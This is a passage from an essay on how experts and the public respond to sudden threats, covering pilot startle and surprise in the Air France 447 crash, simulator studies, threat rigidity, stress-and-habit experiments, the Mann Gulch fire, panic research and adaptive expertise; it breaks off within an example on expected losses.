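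Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, called the analogy between Pearl Harbor and an American air strike on Cuba "silly" and later listed the differences. Japan had attacked without provocation, thousands of miles from its own shores, whereas the Soviets were secretly placing missiles 90 miles from Florida. Tierney adds that Castro and Khrushchev already thought an American attack quite likely. Acheson left out the similarities, which were an air attack without warning and the anger it would cause. Robert Kennedy reportedly argued that the American attack would be worse in one respect, because the United States was so much larger than Cuba.

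The list doesn't show which entries matter. The differences Acheson pointed out bear on whether an attack would have been justified, but they have little bearing on Carter's fear of escalation. An analogy can be a poor moral comparison and still draw attention to a real danger. Neustadt and May also supported their method with case histories rather than trials comparing leaders who used it with those who did not.

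Two committees of the British House of Commons concluded in 2021 that the country's pandemic planning had followed influenza too closely and had learned too little from SARS, which spread in 2003 and is caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes Covid-19. Places that had suffered from SARS, such as Taiwan, moved quickly to test people for Covid-19 and trace their contacts. But SARS was a misleading guide in one important respect. People with SARS seldom infected others before they felt ill, whereas people with Covid-19 often did, as people with influenza can. In January 2020 it was still unclear whether Covid-19 spread this way, and governments had to choose a response before anyone knew.

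## Startle and surprise in the cockpit

A pilot whose autopilot cuts out in a storm has seconds to work out what is happening, and the body reacts before any deliberate thought. This reaction, called startle, is a physical and emotional response to a sudden, intense or threatening event. Surprise is the recognition that events do not match expectations. Pilots often use the two words interchangeably, but startle and surprise have different causes and probably different remedies.

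### From reflex to reframing

Startle begins as a reflex. The facial muscles move about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023). The amygdala, a part of the brain that rapidly checks for threats, sets off this response well within the half second or so that the cortex takes to work out what happened. The arousal fades if the alarm was false, but if the threat is real, stress hormones keep the heart rate and blood pressure up. Startle impairs simple movements for about 3 seconds, complex ones for up to 10, and thinking for 30 to 60.

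Unlike startle, surprise has no set duration. It lasts until the person has explained the event or given up trying. It can also occur without a stimulus, when something expected fails to happen. A lightning strike in a forecast thunderstorm startles pilots but doesn't surprise them much. They are surprised but not startled when the autopilot quietly does something they don't understand.

In 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues published a model of how startle and surprise interact, which Landman developed further in a doctoral thesis (2019). In the model, a pilot perceives, judges and acts in a continuous loop, guided by a frame. After a startling event, the pilot quickly judges the threat and looks more closely at its source, and the loop can then continue as before. A surprising event requires slower thought, and the pilot may have to replace the frame, which Landman calls reframing,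 as in the data-frame theory.

Stress connects startle and surprise. It takes up working memory and pulls attention towards whatever is most striking, which makes it harder for the pilot to reframe the situation when they need to. A pilot who has lost one frame without finding another can only respond to each alarm as it comes.

If startle causes most of the harm, airlines might train pilots to relax or expose them to sudden shocks, but if surprise is the main cause, they should help pilots make sense of baffling situations. Landman's project was originally titled "Inducing startle response in flight crew", but its focus later moved to surprise.

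### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, recovered the flight recorders 23 months later and published its final report in July 2012.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying, who was 32 and had 2,936 hours of experience, said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up while correcting a roll to the right. A stall warning sounded briefly. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but they had switched off that protection when the speed readings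 disagreed.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". He noticed that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:51 the stall warning came on again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, then fell at about 10,000 feet a minute.

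The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. At almost the same moment, the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. By design, the computers rejected readings of the wing's angle to the air when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without those readings. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. The recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

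The recordings show what the pilots did and said. The BEA inferred what they were thinking, and its report mostly words these claims as inferences.

| What the recorders show | What the BEA infers |
|---|---|
| An abrupt nose-up input just after the disconnection | Startle and emotional shock, with too little practice in flying by hand at high altitude |
| Further nose-up inputs that kept the aircraft climbing | Unsettled. Possible reasons include attention fixed on the roll, an earlier wish to climb and mental overload |
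| No mention of the stall warning during its 54 seconds | The pilots may not have taken it in among other alarms, or may not have believed it |
| Thrust cut to idle, with the words "I have the impression we have speed" | The pilot flying may have feared that they were going too fast |
| Full thrust with the nose held high | He may have remembered the stall procedure for take-off, which does not work at high altitude |

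Even what he could see has to be partly reconstructed, because the recorder did not store the speed on the right-hand display, in front of him, or the position of the flight director, a pair of guiding bars on the screen. The BEA worked out that the bars were probably showing nose-up commands during part of the stall, and that he may have followed them.

According to the report's list of findings, neither pilot "formally identified" the stall. The report's account of the causes includes the stronger conclusion that the crew never understood they were stalling. That is very probably true, because nobody named the stall or carried out a recovery, but it is an inference about what they were thinking.

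Startle is a plausible explanation for the first pull on the controls, but a poor one for the crew's later actions. The BEA also found the initial reaction fairly easy to understand, in contrast to its persistence. If the usual estimates are right, the direct effects of the first shock should have largely worn off within a minute, although later alarms could have renewed them and stress could have lasted much longer. Failure to reframe fits the later minutes better. The crew had no explanation for the combination of high nose, full thrust and falling altitude.

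The failure had happened before. A procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, and both co-pilots had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the stream of error messages they saw over the Atlantic. Their stall training had taken place at low altitude, when they knew a stall was coming. Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to carry out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Those crews apparently stayed close to their flight paths. The persistent climb therefore set this flight apart, and it is also the part of the pilot's behaviour that the BEA could least explain.

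Neither co-pilot froze. The pilot flying worked the controls constantly, while the other read out messages, switched instrument sources and called the captain. If the BEA is right about the take-off procedure, the pilot flying was also applying a procedure he had learned for a different situation. The recording gives little sign that either man worked out where the climb would lead, which would have required some understanding of how little margin an airliner has at that height.

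### Familiar events at unfamiliar moments

We can't tell from an accident whether surprise caused the pilots' errors, because there is no second flight on which the same pilots expected the failure. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) came closer by presenting 18 Boeing 747 pilots with events they had trained for, but at different moments than in training. Landman reports that the pilots responded more slowly to unexpected events. They also had more trouble recognising and handling wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) when they didn't expect it. They already knew the correct responses, so the difficulty was probably in recognising when to use them. However, the experimenters did not report checking how surprised the pilots had been.

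In a 2014 study by Schroeder and colleagues, 78 per cent of pilots made errors when recovering from an unexpected stall, even though they had practised the recovery many times. The study did not compare these recoveries with recoveries from an expected stall, so it could not show how many of the errors were due to surprise.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) compared how pilots responded to an expected stall and a surprise one. Twenty airline pilots practised recoveries in a moving simulator and then went through the same stall twice, half of them starting with the expected version. In that version, the researchers told them that a stall would occur as they crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, the pilots believed they had begun a separate experiment on spatial disorientation. Just before the landmark,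 a researcher asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, and while they looked away, a strong tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

The researchers scored four parts of the recommended recovery from the simulator's data.

| Recovery criterion | Pilots meeting it when they expected the stall | Pilots meeting it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
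| Start by lowering the nose, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose far enough and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, the pilots met 2.3 of the four criteria when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not, and none did better when surprised. Their ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10 and their ratings of startle from 1.2 to 4.3, but neither their reported anxiety nor their heart rate differed significantly between the two stalls. This is fairly good evidence that surprise can disrupt a practised procedure without much additional stress.

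The distraction makes the size of the effect uncertain. When surprised, pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, partly because they were looking at the sickness scale. The simulated aircraft tended to drop a wing if the stall continued, so responding late may have left them with more roll to correct, which could explain some of the fall from 16 to 6. The practice session was also short, and pilots often missed steps even when they knew what was coming, so better-trained pilots might be less affected. All 20 pilots recovered safely in both versions.

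### Separating the effects of startle

In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), Chen, Landman and colleagues tried to tell startle and surprise apart. They put 26 professional pilots through eight simulated flights, with events such as a lightning strike, a blank display, a false stall warning and a piece of cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Afterwards they rated how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from 1 to 5.

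Each extra point on the startle rating was associated with responses 49 milliseconds slower, after controlling for surprise, the scenario and differences between pilots. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 15 to 83 milliseconds. Surprise had no significant separate effect on response time, and neither rating was significantly related to accuracy.

The effect of startle is modest. Going from the lowest startle rating to the highest would add about 200 milliseconds, less than the 257 that an engine failure added compared with a normal take-off, regardless of the pilot's rating. The clicking task measures spare attention rather than how well pilots fly. Pilots rated their startle afterwards, so some who had struggled may have remembered the event as more startling than it was.

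Surprise may still be harmful despite this result. The more surprising scenarios slowed pilots more, with a correlation of 0.72, but there were only eight scenarios and they differed in other ways, such as whether the pilot had to struggle with the controls. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have needed too little reframing to burden the pilots. Surprise may matter more for whether pilots carry out the right procedure, which the earlier stall experiment measured. The two studies are therefore compatible, although no experiment discussed here has measured both outcomes in the same pilots.

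Pilots with more flight hours slowed down less (a correlation of −0.60). The analysis was exploratory, and age had almost the same correlation, so the study cannot separate the benefit of experience from other differences between older and younger pilots. It also provides little evidence about events outside anyone's experience.

In a recent laboratory study cited by Chen and colleagues, however, people who did a single mental task performed no worse after a startle, and slightly better when the task was demanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that people in a laboratory feel no threat and can quickly compensate for the startle, whereas a pilot also has to fly the aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the same people the task with and without flying.

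The same objection applies to simulators, though less strongly. Pilots in an experiment expect something to happen. Researchers can't ethically make them believe they are in danger, and must warn them about unpleasant experiences in advance. An event also loses much of its surprise after one use, which limits how often researchers can repeat a test. Real startle is probably stronger, so these experiments may underestimate its effects. Chen and colleagues also tested pilots flying alone. Airliners carry at least two pilots, who can correct each other or, as on Air France 447, become confused together.

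### Routines for recovering

Nobody can rehearse every possible failure, so several trainers have proposed short routines that a pilot can use after any shock, such as Breathe–Analyze–Decide and Reset–Observe–Confirm. Older decision routines start with diagnosing the problem, which a startled pilot may not be ready to do, so the newer ones start with a moment of recovery. Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues evaluated a related method. They do not distinguish startle from surprise in it because the two often occur together and pilots regularly do not tell them apart.

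Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a routine called COOL:

- **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe:** call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
- **Outline:** say what the problem seems to be.
- **Lead:** make a plan and carry it out.

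Twelve airline pilots learned the COOL routine, and 12 others flew the same practice flights without learning it. All 24 then flew four scenarios with startling and surprising faults. The COOL group met 60 per cent of the researchers' criteria for good decisions, compared with 34 per cent in the other group. For example, in a scenario where the cargo shifted, more of the COOL group then flew higher than instructed to gain a safety margin. But the COOL group met only 55 per cent of the criteria for controlling the aircraft in the first moments, compared with 78 per cent in the other group.

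The routine did not improve diagnosis, on which both groups scored 50 per cent, and nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. It seems to have helped by leading pilots to plan cautiously around a fault they did not understand. That is encouraging for unprecedented emergencies, where a correct diagnosis may be impossible. However, each group had only twelve pilots, and those taught the routine used it immediately afterwards.

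The routine's drawbacks came at least partly from bad timing. The researchers had told pilots to control the aircraft before starting it. But of the eight pilots who let the nose rise too far after the cargo shift and whose recordings survived, five began calling out readings before they had brought it down. One took a deep breath and reported that the nose was more than 30 degrees up while the aircraft was still stalling. Taking part in a test may have made them too eager to use the routine, but starting it too early is still dangerous. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began only 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, so a pause would have been safe only once somebody had levelled the aircraft.

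An airline tried something simpler during its regular simulator training. It told pilots who felt overwhelmed to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across their own instruments and their colleague's, to the colleague. Landman reports that very few pilots used the technique in the surprising scenario that followed, and that their feedback showed they generally did not value it. They had received less explanation and practice than the COOL group, so the trial does not show whether the head turn would have helped pilots who had learned it properly.

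## Falling back on habit, freezing and panic under threat

The first shock of an emergency wears off within about a minute, but the danger may last for hours. Two ideas about how people respond to danger have weaker evidence behind them than their fame suggests. One is an influential theory that a lasting threat pushes people back to whatever they do best, which would make them least inventive when they need something new. The other is a cruder belief that most people in danger panic or freeze.

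### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that threat has the same two effects on individuals, groups and organisations. It restricts the information they take in and concentrates control among fewer people. They defined threat as an event in which people foresee harm to their vital interests. Amabile and Conti (1999) later applied this definition to a company that was cutting staff.

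A threatened person attends to fewer cues and returns to familiar responses. A threatened group presses for agreement, plays down dissent and gives its dominant members more say. In a threatened organisation, messages overload communication channels, so managers rely on what they already know. They also centralise authority, enforce procedures more strictly and cut costs.

According to the theory, rigidity can help or harm, depending on how familiar the threat is. If the threat is a slightly worse version of something familiar, such as a large house fire, the well-learned response is probably right, and tight control helps people carry it out quickly. The same response may be useless or dangerous if conditions have changed radically, as in a fire of a kind nobody present has fought.

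Staw and colleagues built this argument by reviewing older research and collected no new data. The three levels may also be less alike than they seem, because rigidity can have different causes. A frightened person's attention narrows for biological reasons, whereas a company's managers may cut costs simply because the company has less money. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of work on the theory and found that researchers had often used it without keeping to its core arguments. It remains unclear which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions.

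### The dominant response

For individuals, the theory draws on an older idea from the psychologists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence that the strength of a response equals drive (how aroused or motivated someone is) multiplied by habit (how well the person has learned the response). The dominant response is the one the person has learned best for that situation.

A driver whose car skids on ice might have a habit strength of 5 for braking hard and 3 for easing off the pedal and steering. At a drive of 1, the response strengths are also 5 and 3, a gap of 2. If fear doubles the drive, they become 10 and 6, and the gap widens to 4.

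Although the ratio between the responses has not changed, the wider gap matters because Hull assumed that response strengths fluctuate at random from moment to moment. The weaker response therefore sometimes wins, but less often when the gap is wider. If these fluctuations give the gap a standard deviation of 2, the driver steers on about 16 per cent of occasions when calm and about 2 per cent when afraid. But if fear made the fluctuations grow in proportion to the drive, the driver would still steer on about 16 per cent of occasions when afraid. The prediction therefore depends on the assumption that the fluctuations do not grow in this way, which is hard to check in a real skid.

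In the formula, an action that nobody has learned has a habit strength of zero, so multiplying it by any level of drive still gives zero. The theory can therefore explain why a frightened person picks the wrong familiar action in an unprecedented emergency, but not how anyone invents a new one.

Robert Zajonc used the same idea in 1965 to explain why an audience improves some performances and worsens others. He argued that the presence of others raises drive, which helps when the dominant response is correct and hinders when it is not. In a later experiment by Zajonc and colleagues, cockroaches ran down a straight track faster in front of other cockroaches but took longer to get through a maze. Charles Bond and Linda Titus pooled 241 studies in 1983 and found the predicted pattern on the whole, but an audience typically accounted for only 0.3 to 3 per cent of the variation in performance.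 These studies also tested the effect of an audience, which is very different from a threat to life.

### Experiments on stress and habit

A more direct test is whether stressed people keep performing an action after they stop wanting its reward. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, recruited 80 students and analysed data from 60. The stressed group held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and a camera recorded them. The others held a hand in warm water with no one watching. Both groups then learned which symbols on a screen were most likely to bring a sip of chocolate milk or orange juice.

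Next, the students ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more. Filling up on oranges, for example, should make orange juice less appealing. When the students returned to the symbols, this time without milk or juice as a reward, the unstressed group chose the symbol for the unwanted drink less often. The stressed group chose it about as often as before, which Schwabe and Wolf took as a sign of habit.

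The students were stressed before they learned the task, so the stress may have changed what they learned rather than how they later chose. An expert in an emergency usually learned the habit years earlier, in calm conditions. Schwabe and Wolf's second experiment, in 2010, was closer to that case because the stress came after the learning, and it gave a similar result.

Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments as exactly as they could in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, with advice from Schwabe and final samples of 80 and 95 people. Neither repetition found the effect. However, the unstressed people did not favour the drink they still wanted either, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. The meal may have been so filling that people lost interest in both drinks. Average hunger ratings fell from 57 to 8 out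 of 100 in the first repetition, compared with 64 to 35 in the original. The repetitions cast doubt on the method's reliability, but they were not a fair test of the theory.

Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, did not use food. Their 129 participants first learned, for each picture, which of two keys turned the screen blue and which turned it orange. Half of them then did a stressful task, either a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a jury, or arithmetic with a foot in ice water. All participants then practised one key per picture 98 times to gain money or avoid losing it. Finally, they had to produce the colours again, which sometimes meant pressing the key they had not practised.

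People made more errors and responded more slowly when the colour they needed conflicted with the practised key, so the practice had created habits. Stress did not increase the effect of this conflict. The data were about five times as likely if stress had no effect as if it had one, which is stronger evidence against a general shift to habit than simply failing to find one. However, the test came after 784 practice trials, when the worst of the stress may have passed.

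Stress may favour habit in some people and some tasks, but nobody has shown that it generally does. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports behaviour and brain recordings that support a shift towards habit, but the shift depended on how much training people had received. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that actions can look habitual when the experimenter has failed to make the reward unattractive. This objection is weaker against the 2009 experiment, where both groups came to find the food they had eaten much less pleasant, but not the other food. Another limitation is that a key press learned in under an hour is a poor stand-in for a drill that a pilot has practised for 20 years.

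### Flexible thinking and risk

Finding a new response also requires people to switch between ways of thinking, an ability called cognitive flexibility, and stress seems to interfere with that. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Shields and colleagues combined 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. Stress lowered cognitive flexibility scores by 0.30 standard deviations, which would put the average stressed person below about 62 per cent of unstressed people, and lowered working memory scores by 0.20 standard deviations.

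The figure for flexibility comes from only six experiments with 280 people, and its plausible range is 0.02 to 0.58. At least one later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found the opposite.

The meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues also found that stress made people better at holding back a response they were about to make. If stress simply strengthened the dominant response, people should have become worse at this. Dang (2017) objected that the meta-analysis had put several of the tasks in the wrong category, and Shields replied that the categories followed earlier research. Even if Shields is right, holding back a button press in a laboratory may be a poor guide to stopping an evacuation or an attack.

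Group experiments only partly support threat rigidity. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly put teams through a business simulation in 1985 and found that threatened teams used less information, as the theory predicts, but did not concentrate control. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas found in 1991 that people in the senior position became more receptive to a partner's views under stress.

Threat can also make people bolder. According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, a meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty found that stressed people sought rewards and took risks more in tasks where doing so was a disadvantage. This behavior fits the tendency to gamble to avoid a loss, and is hard to call rigid unless the person already gambled habitually.

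Studies of firms may help to reconcile the two predictions. *Motivation and Ability* (2024) reports, from experiments and company records, that firms took more risk as their results fell below target, but that those in the deepest trouble took less. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, found that firms at risk of losing knowledge changed their research less. Risk-taking may therefore rise under a moderate threat and fall when survival is at stake. But firms decide over months, so these studies are weak evidence of how a commander with ten minutes would decide.

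### Mann Gulch

Researchers studying how thought collapses under threat most often cite a forest fire in Montana on 5 August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed near Mann Gulch and met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone. Thirteen of the 16 men died. Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, reanalysed the disaster using Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

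The crew expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. At about 5:40 p.m. the foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading them down the gulch towards the river when he saw that the fire had crossed it 200 yards ahead. He turned the men round and led them up a steep, grassy slope towards the ridge. Flames 30 feet high followed at 610 feet a minute, or about 7 miles an hour. Dodge shouted to them to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and told them to lie down in the ashes.

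Once the grass had burned, the main fire would have no fuel there. Dodge lay down in the burnt patch and lived. None of the others joined him. Two, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, got through a crevice in the ridge unhurt. The rest died on the slope or soon afterwards from their burns, and a watch on one body had stopped at 5:56.

Weick argues that the men's understanding of the fire and the roles that made them a crew collapsed together. Few of the men knew one another or Dodge well. The second-in-command, who normally walked at the back and repeated orders, had been leading the line. Dodge had then taken the front and turned them away from the safety of the river without explanation. An order to drop their tools made them wonder whether they were still firefighters. When Dodge lit another fire in their path, it looked like madness. Weick borrows from Sigmund Freud the idea that a group's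 collapse causes its members to panic, rather than the reverse.

In this account, the running men followed the dominant response and Dodge was the exception. Weick writes that the escape fire "should not have happened", because people under pressure return to their most practised responses. He suggests that Dodge devised it from things he already knew, such as that a fire needs fuel and that, under Forest Service guidelines, men in danger were to start a backfire if they could, to work through the fire and to choose where it met them. But most of Dodge's experience was in timber, where an escape fire would not have worked, and there is no evidence that he had heard of the technique.

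The same guidelines told firefighters to get to the top of a ridge, where there is less to burn. Running uphill was therefore a trained response, and Dodge himself had ordered it minutes earlier. The men may have been following that training rather than panicking. A foreman they hardly knew proposed a plan they had never seen, with no time to explain it over the noise, and they kept to the one they understood, as did the two who escaped unhurt.

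There is little evidence of what the men felt. Weick had no new data, Dodge had died five years after the fire, and Maclean interviewed the two surviving runners almost three decades after it. When Maclean took them back to the gulch, they remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than the time after. Weick thinks that Sallee and Rumsey controlled their fear by staying together, but they may have survived simply because they were faster or closer to the crevice.

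Weick made opposite arguments about the firefighters' tools at Mann Gulch. In 1993 he described the men as throwing their tools away, and called this a cause of their collapse. In a 1996 article on Mann Gulch and a later fire in Colorado, he argued that firefighters had died because they would not let go of their tools. The second version, which fits a story about habit, has become the popular one.

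Other writers put less weight on the crew's state of mind. Richard Rothermel, a fire scientist who helped Maclean reconstruct the fire's speed, titled his analysis *Mann Gulch Fire: A Race That Couldn't Be Won*. On that view, most of a well-organised crew would still have died running for the ridge, because of the slope and the grass. In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) studied a fire that killed 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. They argue that researchers since Weick have looked too little at how people's actions shape the situation they are trying to understand. In their account, the fire at Yarnell Hill kept changing and the crew kept being drawn into reacting to it, so they never had the chance to make sense of it.

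Mann Gulch shows that one person can invent a response under mortal threat, but it is much weaker evidence that threat stopped the others from thinking.

### Panic among the public

Trained firefighters did not clearly panic, and whether ordinary people do depends largely on what "panic" means. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined it in 1954 as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight that ignores both other people and the likely consequences. Running from a burning building does not meet that definition, though trampling a friend on the way to a locked door might.

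Quarantelli drew on many interviews with disaster survivors and found that panic was rare. He concluded that it arises when people believe they may be trapped but could still get out, and feel powerless and on their own. People who know that escape is impossible, such as miners behind a rockfall, seldom panic.

The Beverly Hills Supper Club fire in Kentucky killed 165 people in May 1977. The sociologist Norris Johnson later studied survivors' statements to the police and found that most people had left in an orderly way and helped their families and friends, despite conditions that seemed likely to cause panic. Waiting staff had led out the customers at their own tables. The club was overcrowded, and most of the dead were in or near a packed cabaret room. A teenage busboy, Walter Bailey, had walked onto the stage, taken the microphone and pointed out the exits, but some of the audience thought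 he was part of the comedy act and stayed in their seats. Disorder came mainly at the end, when smoke reached people still queuing to get out.

About 17,400 people were in the twin towers of the World Trade Center when the first aircraft struck on 11 September 2001. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which interviewed more than 1,000 survivors, estimated that over 99 per cent of those below the impact floors got out. This is strong evidence against mass panic on the stairs.

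John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies for a 2009 study. The survivors described far more help than selfishness, and the help was often between strangers. Those who felt most strongly that everyone was in it together also described the most help. Drury and colleagues argue that a shared danger can turn a crowd of strangers into a group, which is nearly the reverse of what Weick thinks happened at Mann Gulch.

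These studies lack accounts from people who died, and survivors may not admit to having pushed others. But the World Trade Center figure supports the same conclusion and does not depend on anyone's honesty.

### Three reasons for standing still

Doing too little, or acting too late, is the more common problem. It is usually called normalcy bias, a tendency to treat signs of danger as if conditions were still normal. Like plan continuation bias, the term describes the behaviour without explaining it. At least three different causes can produce behaviour that looks the same from outside.

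Many animals freeze when they detect a predator. They stop moving and their hearts slow down. In 2010, Karin Roelofs and colleagues found a faint version of this in people. Women standing on a platform that measured their balance swayed less, and their heart rates dropped, when they looked at pictures of angry faces. This biological freezing is usually brief and alert, and many researchers see it as preparation for action. It differs from the prolonged stillness of a passenger who sits in a burning aircraft.

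People also delay to find out what is happening. Survivors of the twin towers commonly talked to colleagues, looked for information and collected their belongings before leaving. Checking first can be sensible, since most alarms are false, but the information people get may be wrong. A few minutes before the second aircraft hit the south tower, an announcement there told people that the building was safe and that they could return to their offices.

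Other people's calm can mislead in the same way. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke poured into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Those with the actors stayed silent because they took the actors' calm as evidence that there was no danger, not because they were paralysed.

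Finally, someone may be trying to act but have no learned response to use. The psychologist John Leach proposed this explanation in *Why People 'Freeze' in an Emergency* (2004). He estimated that choosing between known actions takes a second or two, while devising a new one takes at least eight to ten seconds in good conditions. If the danger grows faster than that, the person does nothing. The remedy would be to give people a response in advance, for instance by having them find the nearest exit before take-off, or to have somebody shout a simple order.

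Leach's article is better known for its claim that, in a disaster, 10 to 15 per cent of people stay fairly calm and act effectively, about 75 per cent are stunned and bewildered, and 10 to 15 per cent behave in ways that make matters worse. These figures closely match those the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst published in 1951, which were 12 to 25 per cent, about three-quarters, and 10 to 25 per cent. Tyhurst based his on observations and interviews after a few disasters, including fires and a flood. Leach's did not come from a new count of people in emergencies.

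Such figures are rough impressions from a few events, as the width of Tyhurst's ranges shows. The popular claim that three-quarters of people freeze is also a misreading of Tyhurst's estimate. The stunned majority had narrowed attention and showed little emotion, but many of them were moving about and acting automatically. There is also no reason to expect the same share of people to be stunned in a sinking ship, a slow flood and an office evacuation.

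### From the public to experts

Some of these findings apply to professionals better than others. Panic should be at least as rare among professionals as among the public, since they have roles, colleagues and somebody to look after, and the waiting staff at the Supper Club behaved well with much less training. Professionals surely also delay to seek information, because they too take their colleagues' calm as a sign that all is well. It is hard to say how far the findings on physical freezing apply. Training may shorten it, but the studies described here did not test experienced people in real danger.

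In an unprecedented emergency, an expert, like an airline passenger, has no learned response that fits. The passenger may therefore do nothing, but the expert knows many responses that nearly fit and is more likely to do something familiar and wrong. Only two of the anaesthesia residents who faced the blocked breathing tube stalled, and neither co-pilot of Air France 447 froze. If that pattern is general, an observer who looks only for freezing will miss most of the experts' mistakes.

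*Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests that airline-style crew training, which teaches juniors to speak up and captains to listen, could make responses to large and unfamiliar emergencies less rigid. The proposal draws on theory and earlier findings but still needs a direct test. Such training would address one difficulty at Mann Gulch, where one man had a workable idea but the crew wasn't in the habit of talking to him.

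## Routine and adaptive expertise

In an unfamiliar emergency, experts often use a familiar method that doesn't work, but a few, like Wagner Dodge at Mann Gulch, devise one that does. In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine from adaptive expertise, which may help explain the difference. Routine expertise is fast, accurate performance on familiar problems. Adaptive expertise also includes knowing why methods work, so a person can devise new ones for new problems.

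*Adaptive Expertise in Continuing Pharmacy Professional Development* gives a fast-food worker as an example of a routine expert, who can become very efficient at a set routine without being able to explain the steps. If the fryer runs cool one day, a worker who knows only that chips take three minutes will serve them half raw, while one who understands how the hot oil cooks them will leave them in longer.

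Experts can also innovate too much. *Combining adaptive expertise and (critically) reflective practice* reviews the work of Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, who argued that experts need to balance innovation with efficiency. A fire crew that devised a new method for every kitchen fire would lose time on a problem it already knew how to solve.

Hatano and Inagaki thought that people were more likely to develop adaptive expertise if their work varied, if they could experiment without serious consequences for mistakes, and if those around them valued understanding as well as results. Real emergencies vary a lot, but the consequences of mistakes are severe, so most experimenting has to happen in training. Later writers add that adaptive experts keep questioning how good they are. *Exploring an EAP writing teacher's adaptive expertise and adaptive teaching practices* cites research suggesting that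 routine experts can perform well for years but probably stop learning.

Not everyone accepts the distinction between routine and adaptive expertise. *Expertise in Coach Development* cites Ward and others, who suggest that nobody can become an expert without being adaptable. This is plausible for firefighters, since no two fires are quite the same. It may be better to think of expertise as a range, from people who can adjust a method slightly to people who can replace it.

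### When the stakes change

If a rule works, why does it matter whether an expert knows the reason for it? Suppose that withdrawing a crew from a burning building causes a loss of 1 unit, in time and property, and that a collapse with the crew inside causes a loss of 50. Withdrawing avoids the larger loss. If the probability of collapse is *p*, staying has an expected loss of 50*p*, so withdrawing is better when 50*p* is greater than 1, which means when *p* is above 2 per cent.

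A commander who has worked in many such buildings has learned to leave at about that level of risk without calculating it. The commander is then called to a building where the loss from a collapse would be 500, perhaps because it would burst a tank of toxic gas, and others could make the tank safe if the crew withdrew.

| Risk of collapse | Expected cost of staying, ordinary building | Expected cost of staying, new building | What the commander does by the learned rule | Better choice in the new building |
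|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | Stays | Stay |
| 1% | 0.5 | 5 | Stays | Withdraw |
| 3% | 1.5 | 15 | Withdraws | Withdraw |

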